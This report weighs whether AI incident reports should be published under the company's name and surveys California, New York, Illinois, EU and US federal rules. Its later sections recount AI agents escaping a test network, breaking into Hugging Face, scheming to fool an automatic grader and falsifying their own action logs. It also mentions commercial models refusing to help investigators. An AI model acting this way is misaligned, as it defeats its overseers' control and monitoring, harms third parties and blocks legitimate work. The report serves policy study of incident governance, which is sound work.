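# Should AI incident reports name the company and be published?

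## What an incident report contains and who may read it

An AI incident report is a written account of an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have caused it. The company that built or ran the system usually writes the report and sends it to a public authority. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report some incidents. In October 2026, a White House task force put an official in charge of designing a way for developers to alert the federal government too, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

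Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad duty in US law to disclose dangerous model behavior publicly. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, wrote that companies now decide how, when and what to report. An authority that receives incident reports has to decide whether to publish them and, if it does, whether to name the company. Both questions arose for hospitals, airlines, pipeline operators and telephone companies long before they arose for AI developers.

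### An invented incident

Suppose a developer called Alder wants to know how well its new model can break into computers. Alder's engineers build a mock company on a closed network and set an AI agent, a model that can operate software by itself over many steps, to attack it. Someone leaves a connection to the internet open. The agent cannot find the mock company, finds a real payroll firm with a similar name, guesses an administrator's password and copies the records of 400 employees. An engineer reads the logs the next morning, stops the run and telephones the firm. (Real cases resemble this one: in 2026 OpenAI agents breached the AI company Hugging Face, as the research institute GovAI described in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.)

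Alder's report might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | Break-in on the night of 3 March; discovery on 4 March |
| Model | Name and version of the model, and the tools it could use |
| What happened | The agent left the test network, entered a payroll firm's system and copied files |
| People affected | The payroll firm and 400 employees of its clients |
| Cause | An open internet connection; the agent disregarded signs that the target was real |
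| Repair | Alder deleted the files, closed the connection and now has a second engineer check the network before each test |
| Company | Alder |

Official forms require more. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, lists nine items (set out by the law firm act legal in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They include evidence of the model's involvement, any steps the company recommends to the authority, and any related pattern of near misses. The company can supply the root-cause analysis after its first report. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, drafted a template that has the company mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, and describe what the system did before offering any explanation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis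 for AI Agents*, want reports on incidents with agents to include the exact model and system version, because investigators need them to reconstruct the event.

Outsiders could fill in some of these rows without Alder's help, since the payroll firm knows when it lost the files and whose they were. But only Alder knows which model did it, why the connection was open and what the agent wrote in its logs. Public databases have gathered more than 9,000 AI incidents since 2016 (*Whose Risks Count?*, 2026), but they often lack the information other companies would need to prevent a repeat. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) attributes this partly to industry and government not taking part. A company's own report therefore mainly adds the rows on cause and repair, and their usefulness depends on how frankly the company fills them in.

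### Incidents and near misses

Wei and Heim use "incident" for events that harmed someone or something and for near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Alder's case is a harm event because records were stolen. If the agent had guessed the wrong password and given up, it would have been a near miss. Conditions that make harm possible are not incidents until something happens. For example, the agent's skill at guessing passwords is a hazard, and the same skill on a network with an open connection is a hazardous situation.

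Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. Sidhu and colleagues found that the EU's AI law and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, count only events that lead to actual harm, while the volunteer-run AI Incident Database also accepts "near harm".

Whether reports must cover near misses affects how much there is to learn from them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also give an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm. Nobody knows whether AI systems fail in similar proportions. But near misses are the easiest incidents to keep quiet about. Employees may complain if their records leak, but a payroll firm may never notice one failed login. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has proposed that authorities accept reports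 from journalists and ordinary citizens as well as compulsory reports from companies. That would catch some of what companies leave out, but not much of what happens inside their own test networks.

### Publication and naming

Once Alder has filed its report, somebody has to decide whether anyone besides the authority may read an account of the event, and whether that account carries Alder's name. Arguments about secrecy tend to run these two decisions together. They combine in at least five ways:

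- The regulator alone reads it. Alder sends the form to the authority, which files it away. This is a confidential report: the recipient knows who sent it and does not make it public.
- Companies share it without names. Other developers receive a note that a test agent reached the internet through an open connection, with advice on how to check for the same fault.
- The public gets totals. The authority's yearly review states that developers filed eleven reports of agents leaving test networks, up from four. This is an aggregated report.
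- The public gets accounts without names. The authority posts two pages on the payroll case after taking out Alder's name and the details that point to Alder. This is a de-identified report.
- The public gets accounts with names. The authority, or Alder itself, posts the same two pages and states that the agent was Alder's. This is named publication.

Anonymizing an incident report can be difficult because the model's version number, one of the most useful facts in the report for an investigator, also identifies the developer.

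Wei and Heim use "de-identified" more strictly, as a synonym for anonymous, meaning that nobody except the sender ever knows who sent the report. This kind of anonymity suits a nurse or a junior engineer better than a corporation. In most of the compulsory company reporting systems Wei and Heim examined, at least the authority knows the company's identity. An authority that doesn't know who filed a report cannot easily ask follow-up questions, such as what else was on the network.

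Wei and Heim reviewed 30 articles that discussed or proposed AI reporting systems. Of these, 21 did not discuss anonymity for whoever files a report, and 14 did not mention what the recipient should do after receiving one.

### Reporting to an authority and sharing among companies

A company can tell a regulator or its competitors about a failure, and these two kinds of disclosure work differently. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, gives the industry's own account of the difference. The Forum is an association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

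The Forum uses "incident reporting" to mean formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. Each report follows a particular event, a law or an agreement usually requires it, and the information travels one way. Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions among developers, researchers and governments, who expect to get something back. The Forum treats incident response, the practical work of containing the damage, as separate from both. For example, Alder is reporting when it sends its form to the authority, and sharing information when its security staff warn their counterparts at a rival about open connections.

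The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information with one another: exploitable flaws in models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum argues that participants stop sharing if they fear a penalty, a lawsuit or giving a competitor an advantage. It therefore concludes that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better than compulsory reports do, and that taking part in an exchange should not by itself create a duty to report.

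The reasoning is plausible, but the companies have an interest in its conclusion, which would keep many near misses out of a regulator's files. The Frontier Model Forum also says that the first year of sharing brought concrete safety improvements at member firms, but the brief describes none of them, and outsiders cannot read what members share. At a workshop of the US standards agency NIST two days later, the Forum said that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting.

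Wei and Heim reserve the word "disclosure" for the release of information to the public or to the people affected. Reporting and sharing, as defined above, do not make information public.

### Candor, deterrence and learning

The choice among the five arrangements matters because it may change what companies do. Three effects are at stake.

Candor is how fully and promptly an organization looks for, records and reports its own failures. It starts before anyone fills in a form, since Alder had to keep logs and an engineer had to read them. Wei and Heim cite work by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) suggesting that firms that expect incident documents to be used in later lawsuits may deliberately write less down. A rule that makes companies fear lawsuits can therefore keep information from being recorded, and a duty to report won't recover it.

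Deterrence is the extra care an organization takes because a failure would harm it. For example, Alder pays for a second engineer to check the network because it lost customers after its last mistake, or because a regulator fined it.

Learning means that other organizations use one organization's failure to prevent the same failure. *WHO Draft Guidelines for Adverse Event Reporting and Learning Systems* (Leape and Abookire, 2005) describes a hospital where someone mistakenly connects an oxygen tube to a patient's intravenous line and air enters the bloodstream. The connectors look alike and the room is dim. Acting alone, the hospital might order its staff to label every tube, which the guidelines call a weak and cumbersome solution. If the hospital reports the case, analysts who find others like it can press manufacturers to make connectors that do not fit together. Otherwise the lessons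 stay "trapped within the walls of that hospital". The guidelines add that reporting does not improve safety unless someone acts on the reports.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's test agents compromised another company's systems, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The news prompted people to look, but the episode doesn't show whether they would have looked as hard if OpenAI had not been named, because everyone learned what had happened and who was responsible at the same time.

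### Why learning and accountability call for opposite rules

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, among them nuclear power, aviation, rail, dams and pharmaceuticals, and worked out seven dimensions on which any system can vary:

1. its goal, which may be learning or accountability;
2. who files reports and who receives them;
3. the type of incident, which may concern safety, rights or security;
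4. how far the danger has to go before it counts, from a bare hazard to actual harm;
5. whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory;
6. who knows the reporter's identity: everyone, a few trusted parties, or nobody;
7. what the recipient does next: share the information, disclose it, investigate, or punish.

A reporting system's goal tends to determine who receives the reports, whether reporting is compulsory, and which incidents it covers. Wei and Heim use "accountability" to mean holding companies responsible for past harm through penalties or corrective orders, and deterring future carelessness, so it largely includes deterrence. A system with this goal must send reports to a regulator, because only a regulator can impose a penalty. Reporting has to be compulsory, since few companies would volunteer a report that could get them fined, and the system usually concentrates on serious harm.

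A system built for learning also needs reports of near misses and hazards. An authority cannot easily compel companies to report these, because it seldom knows they exist. It has to encourage voluntary reports, usually by promising not to punish the reporter and often by having the reports go to a body with no power to punish anyone. The two sets of rules can conflict. If an authority invites Alder to describe its mistakes voluntarily and then fines Alder for them, Alder will stop volunteering reports. Wei and Heim conclude that systems with both goals are possible in theory but rare in practice, and that a government that wants both may need to build two systems.

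Wei and Heim's method limits that conclusion. They looked for common and recommended practice across industries, which shows what designers have chosen and why but does not measure how much a given rule reduces candor. Much of the research they cite also concerns individuals. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. A physician who fears for their career is in a different position from a frontier developer with a legal department and a statutory duty to report. Wei and Heim note that there is little research on anonymity where companies are required to report.

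Mandatory reporting can also work. A study by Kesari (2023) looked at US laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because companies took more care. Some of those laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key.

### The case for names and the case for confidentiality

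Supporters of named publication start with the people harmed. The 400 employees in the payroll case had no say in Alder's test and no way to prevent the theft, but Alder could have prevented it. A public account that names Alder gives it a reason to do so next time, because customers, insurers and investors can act on what they read. *Whose Risks Count?* makes this argument and points to US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. Published totals and accounts that omit the company's name put no such pressure on any particular company, and they leave the employees unable to tell whom to hold responsible.

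Publishing incident reports also opens the regulator to scrutiny, since outsiders can't tell whether it acted on reports they can't read. Wei and Heim observe that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make them look bad. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent AI incidents from independent researchers, government testers, breached companies and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already required reports.

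Defenders of confidentiality argue that Alder is often the only one that knows about its own failures, especially near misses. A frank account of their cause is what a plaintiff's lawyer or a competitor would most want, so if the account will be published under Alder's name, Alder has reason to make it vaguer or to classify the event as one it need not report. Other developers can check their own test networks for open connections without knowing which company had one. Defenders also argue that a detailed public account of how an agent broke in may help the next intruder, even if it doesn't name the company.

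Both sides can accept most of each other's premises. They disagree about what Alder would do when an engineer finds a failed break-in that nobody outside the company has noticed. Naming companies protects people if the prospect of publicity mostly makes Alder secure its next test, but if it mostly makes Alder stop reading the logs, everyone loses the warning those logs could have provided.

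## What present laws do with a report once it is filed

No American or European law that requires frontier developers to report incidents makes the authority publish the reports with the company's name. California, New York and Illinois exempt the reports from public-records requests and plan to issue yearly totals. EU officials have a duty of confidentiality. The US federal government has no general reporting law and relies on voluntary reports.

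| Regime | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | Public-records status | What the authority publishes | Company named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt | Yearly anonymized totals, first due January 1, 2027 | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt | Yearly anonymized totals and safety information, from January 1, 2028 | No |
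| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Exempt | Yearly anonymized totals and safety information, by January 1, 2029 | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | AI Office | Officials must respect confidentiality | No routine publication | No |
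| US federal practices | Developers that choose to | None in law | Three federal agencies, including NIST | General federal records law | No duty to publish | No duty to name |

In the three states, the 24-hour report goes to the police or another suitable authority. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

### Which events companies must report

An authority can publish or withhold only the reports it receives, and the state laws require companies to file very few. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, makes frontier developers report "critical safety incidents" involving their largest models, which the law defines as those that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. An event can qualify in four ways:

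- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and it must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

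A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain kinds of help, such as giving expert assistance with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

Alder would not have to report the payroll case to California. The agent copied 400 people's records, but it hurt nobody, caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, and did not deceive Alder. Merken and Scarcella note that all 50 states have data-breach laws, so the payroll firm might have to notify the 400 employees.

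The same problem arose with a real case. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the facts then public with the law's four definitions. Three of them require actual harm on a scale that the breach did not reach. The deception category was harder to rule out, because it depends on three conditions:

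- *Deception of the developer.* The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and stole the answers to their own test, but nobody outside the company could tell whether they had tried to hide it.
- *No test designed to provoke the behavior.* The breach happened during a test, but OpenAI had designed that test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and apparently did not expect an attack on a real company.
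- *A materially increased risk of catastrophe.* Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to satisfy, since the breach injured nobody and cost little money.

They also object to the order of events the law assumes. A company often can't know whether a model deceived it until somebody investigates, and the incident report is supposed to supply the information for that investigation. According to Fischer and Presta, no AI agent's escape had clearly met the definition, which is essentially the same in all three states, by the end of November 2026.

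California's legislators narrowed the definition late in the bill's passage. At a hearing on an earlier version, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, gave loss of control over a model and major cyberattacks as examples of what companies would have to report, according to a transcript by the news organization CalMatters. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes that followed. To answer opponents, legislators limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. The act's whistleblower protections still use a wider definition, which covers the theft of a model's weights if it damages property, even if it injures nobody.

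Even before those changes, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in July 2025 that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk would capture "only the most dire situations". At the time, the bill set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured. The final law lowered it to 50.

With a threshold this high, confidentiality keeps little secret in most cases. An event that kills dozens of people will become public whether or not the developer's report does. Confidentiality matters most for the deception category, because a company may be the only one that knows its model has misled it. A company can also argue most easily in this category that it has nothing to report.

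### What California does with a report

Suppose Alder's agent had also altered its own activity logs to hide the break-in from Alder's monitoring software, and Alder decided this did show an increased risk of catastrophe. Alder would then have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency.

The official form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. It does not cover the cause or the repair, which are the most useful parts of Alder's account. Alder may file an amended report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena list what such a form leaves out, including how hard it was for the agent to escape, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. They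 want agencies to have the power to investigate and demand those details.

The office must review Alder's report, though it may choose not to review incident reports from the public. The office or the attorney general may then pass Alder's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. They must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. The law does not list other AI developers as recipients, so it gives the state no direct way to send Alder's account to a rival whose test network has the same fault.

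A journalist who asks for the report will not get it, because SB 53 exempts it from the California Public Records Act. The exemption covers the whole report and has no end date. It does not stop Alder from publishing its own account.

The exemption also gives Alder only limited protection, because SB 53 does not bar a court or a prosecutor from using an incident report. Hoefer notes that a candid report could help a plaintiff. If companies hold back mainly because they fear lawsuits, exempting reports from public-records requests won't make them much more candid. GovAI recommends that governments try safe harbors, which would address that fear more directly.

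The exemption applies to reports of critical safety incidents. If Alder voluntarily reported the original payroll case, which falls below that threshold, it could not be sure the exemption applied. Other rules might still protect Alder's trade secrets, but a company that wants to keep a near miss confidential has a reason not to report it to the state.

Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to report an incident. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not include them.

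### California's yearly report

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The law defines neither "anonymized" nor "aggregated", but together they seem to rule out even a de-identified account of a single incident, which would be anonymized but not aggregated. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

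The law requires the office to send this report to the legislature and the governor but does not mention publication. The Assembly committee's analysis, however, describes the yearly summaries as public. California also lists the report in an online register of documents that agencies must submit to the legislature, under the title *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The listing has a column for a link to each edition. In August 2026 it showed no report, and the first is due on January 1, 2027.

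That first edition may have little to count. If its total is zero, readers will not know whether developers had a safe year, missed their own failures, or had failures that fell below the threshold. The total would exclude the Hugging Face breach, one of the year's best-known AI incidents.

### California's reasons for confidentiality

California's constitution requires legislators to justify any law that limits public access to government records. The Legislature did so in a single sentence at the end of SB 53. It found that publishing the reports could endanger the public or "compromise the response to an incident".

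Both dangers are real while an incident is ongoing or a flaw is unfixed. For example, a detailed account of how Alder's agent fooled the monitoring software could help someone defeat the same software elsewhere. The danger shrinks once developers have fixed the flaw, but the exemption continues. The finding also does not explain why the yearly summary should leave out the company's name when it contains no technical details. It does not mention candor or claim that developers would report less if the public could read their reports.

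The committee's September analysis comes closer to making that argument. The committee says the summaries will not reveal which developer a report concerns, and expects the reporting system to "foster greater cooperation" between regulators and industry. But it cites no evidence that naming companies would reduce that cooperation.

The law also drew on the work of a group of experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Their report on frontier AI policy, published in June 2025, recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. Three business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, later quoted the report in a letter, reproduced in the committee's analysis, that asked for stronger protection of sensitive information. In the quoted passage, the experts wrote that governments can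 publish general details of AI risks without harming security. They wanted more care with specific vulnerabilities, so that the companies able to fix them get notice "prior to broader disclosure". This reasoning supports delaying publication but gives little support to an exemption with no end date.

The associations worried mostly about a different document, the summary that large frontier developers must send the state, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they find in using their models internally. They feared that criminals or foreign governments would steal these summaries from the state's computers. Legislators had already removed the underlying risk assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules.

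SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans under their own names, including how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the full version for five years and describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why. The legislature could have applied the same rule to incident reports, but the public has no right to read what Alder tells the state about an actual incident.

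### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles California's law because of a political compromise. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the original bill or replace its entire text with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The compromise adopted much of California's wording and kept some of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

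That version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The period starts when a company determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't delay its report until an internal investigation has removed all doubt.

The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says that the state's law expands access to incident reports compared with California's. Under the final text, only officials gain access. New York's office may send reports to other government bodies at its discretion, and it "may consider" the risk to trade secrets and security, whereas California's officials must strongly consider it. New York's office may also share developers' summaries of the risks from internal use, which California's and Illinois's sharing rules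 leave out. Incident reports, including copies the office sends to other agencies, remain exempt from New York's public-records law.

The yearly reports in New York and Illinois could be more informative than California's. Besides anonymized totals, each report must include any information that the agency "deems relevant to frontier model safety". An agency could reasonably use that clause to publish a de-identified account of one incident and its cause, as long as the account did not compromise trade secrets or security. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029, so it is not yet known whether either agency will do this.

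The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general at the same time. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. New York's office must consider forwarding reports to the attorney general, who can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

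These arrangements suit accountability better than learning. A developer in Illinois must describe its failure directly to the state's attorney general, so its lawyers have good reason to check every sentence, even though the law keeps the description from the public.

Illinois does require one kind of publication that names the company. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law's rules on safety plans. It must then publish the auditor's report on its website, with sensitive parts removed. The plans have to cover how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the public could learn from an audit that Alder handled incidents badly, even though the incident reports stay confidential. The audit requirement does not cover the law's separate section on incident reporting, so the auditor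 does not have to check whether Alder filed every report it owed.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report to national authorities.

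A serious incident can involve death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. This threshold is much lower than California's. A single death can be enough, and the theft of 400 people's records might count as an infringement of their rights, so Alder might have to report the theft in the EU even though it could keep it to itself in California.

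Even so, Fischer and Presta doubt that the definition covers the Hugging Face breach. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office anyway. The office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, the latest step in Fischer and Presta's account of November 30, 2026.

The investigation shows that a confidential report can still put pressure on a company if the authority reads it critically and asks for more. The public could follow the dispute only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had already announced the breach themselves. Article 78 requires the authorities to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain under the Act, including trade secrets. Outsiders may therefore never see the report that the office found inadequate, and without it they cannot easily judge whether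 OpenAI left out something important or the office asked for too much.

Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78 does let the Commission and EU governments exchange information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. American officials might then learn from the EU about an American company's incident that no American law required it to report. Other developers have no assurance of learning about an incident. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require companies to share an incident's lessons routinely across the industry, and do not require an independent outside investigation.

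### Voluntary reports in Washington

In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Congress has not passed a general law that makes this binding. A bill described by Merken and Scarcella would require companies to report dangerous behavior, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight, but it was still pending in September. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, is in charge of designing the task force's reporting process, which is to cover breaches, hacks and other incidents.

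In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA jointly issued more detailed, voluntary practices for developers that train and test advanced agents. As Hoefer describes them, the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and, by doing so, compromises the rules or safeguards that its operator set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Companies can report both incidents and near-misses to the agencies.

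The practices also call for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agent did, and a root-cause analysis. A company that followed them would record most of what California's form omits. Alder's payroll case would probably count as a control incident, and a single failed login at the payroll firm could count as a near miss. The practices are voluntary, although they use the broadest American definition of an incident and the one most likely to produce useful reports.

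If federal reporting becomes compulsory, it could replace some reporting to the states. All three state laws allow a developer to comply by meeting a federal standard at least as strict as the state's own. New York would still require copies of the federal reports. California might not receive any, and its yearly report covers only incidents its own office has reviewed, so incidents reported only to the federal government could be missing from the state's totals. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if that standard also requires independent audits.

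### Australia

Australia's government began planning tougher rules for AI companies after an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A law can prevent such delays by setting a deadline and naming an office to receive reports, as the three American states have done. But their laws probably would not have required OpenAI to report this breach, because it is not known to have injured anyone or caused enough damage to qualify.

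## What AI companies disclosed under their own names in 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all acknowledged in 2026 that their AI agents had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. No general law required them to tell the public, so each company decided what to publish and when. Their disclosures give some idea of what people would learn if publication stayed voluntary.

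### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never released. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards for the test and meant to keep the models off the internet. They got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. They read some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

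Most of the dates below come from the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in earlier OpenAI runs get onto the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team notices some of the activity. |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alarm about agents taking the ExploitGym test. The staff on call decide that the test can continue. |
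| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shuts the system down. |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts the tests. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. |
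| July 19 | Another alarm goes off at OpenAI. |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face login details among files its agents had stored, and contacts Hugging Face again. The companies conclude that they are probably investigating the same incident. |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
| July 28–29 | OpenAI adds to its statement, and Hugging Face publishes a technical account. |
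| August 5 | OpenAI staff describe the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs. |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared three days after the break-in ended. It described an autonomous AI system that had carried out thousands of actions over a weekend, listed the repairs, and advised users to replace their access tokens. It also reported that commercial AI models had refused to help analyze the attack because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers, and it advised other companies to have such a model ready.

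OpenAI named itself about a day after connecting its models to the Hugging Face breach, well within the 15 days California allows for reporting to the state. But it was unlikely to stay anonymous, because Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server among the traces of the breach.

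### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI (2026) titled its first statement *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. The title was mild, but OpenAI admitted the main facts, that its own models had escaped a test and broken into another company. It called its findings preliminary and revised or expanded several of them over the next five weeks.

OpenAI's July statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. An internal alarm did go off on July 19, but OpenAI did not link it to Hugging Face until the two companies spoke, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. The July statement also did not mention the warnings from May and June. OpenAI disclosed those in its technical report and conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.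 The people who wrote the July statement may not have known about the warnings. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped in early July that agents were communicating with one another on a large scale.

On July 28, OpenAI added that its models had used accounts on four other services during the incident. It also corrected its first statement, which had called the second model a "pre-release model", to say that it had never intended to release that model. The correction may matter legally because, as TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, the EU's reporting duty begins once a company puts a model on the market.

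On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted the details released so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). OpenAI had already said on July 21 that it would share more when its investigation ended, so it is hard to tell how much difference this pressure made.

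OpenAI, the company responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, published a less technical account of it than Hugging Face did. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that Hugging Face had included lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's 37-page report was almost all text. OpenAI left out the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at Black Hat, and the instructions its researchers had given the agents. Leaving out some details could be sensible, since technical detail can help future attackers. That reasoning does not obviously apply to the instructions, and OpenAI did not respond when Forlini asked about them.

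### What the outside inquiry could establish

OpenAI also let outsiders examine part of the evidence. METR, a research organization that studies the risks of AI agents, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks.

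METR also reached a different conclusion about the motive from OpenAI's first statement, which said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They expected the automatic grader to check whether they had solved the tasks honestly, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

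The difference affects what other companies should learn. Developers who read only the July statement might have concluded that they should store test answers more securely. METR's account suggests that they should also remove impossible tasks and watch how agents respond when they cannot succeed.

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Incident reports, whether published or confidential, depend on such records. In about 7% of the records it reviewed, METR found false entries, all of them small and easy to spot. It could not rule out more successful tampering, particularly after July 13, when agents gained more control of OpenAI's systems.

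The inquiry had wide gaps, most of them agreed in advance. OpenAI limited it to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the events of May and the later break-ins into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation, its repairs or whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern. They could not run the research model that had led the attack. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims.

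There were too many records for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have.

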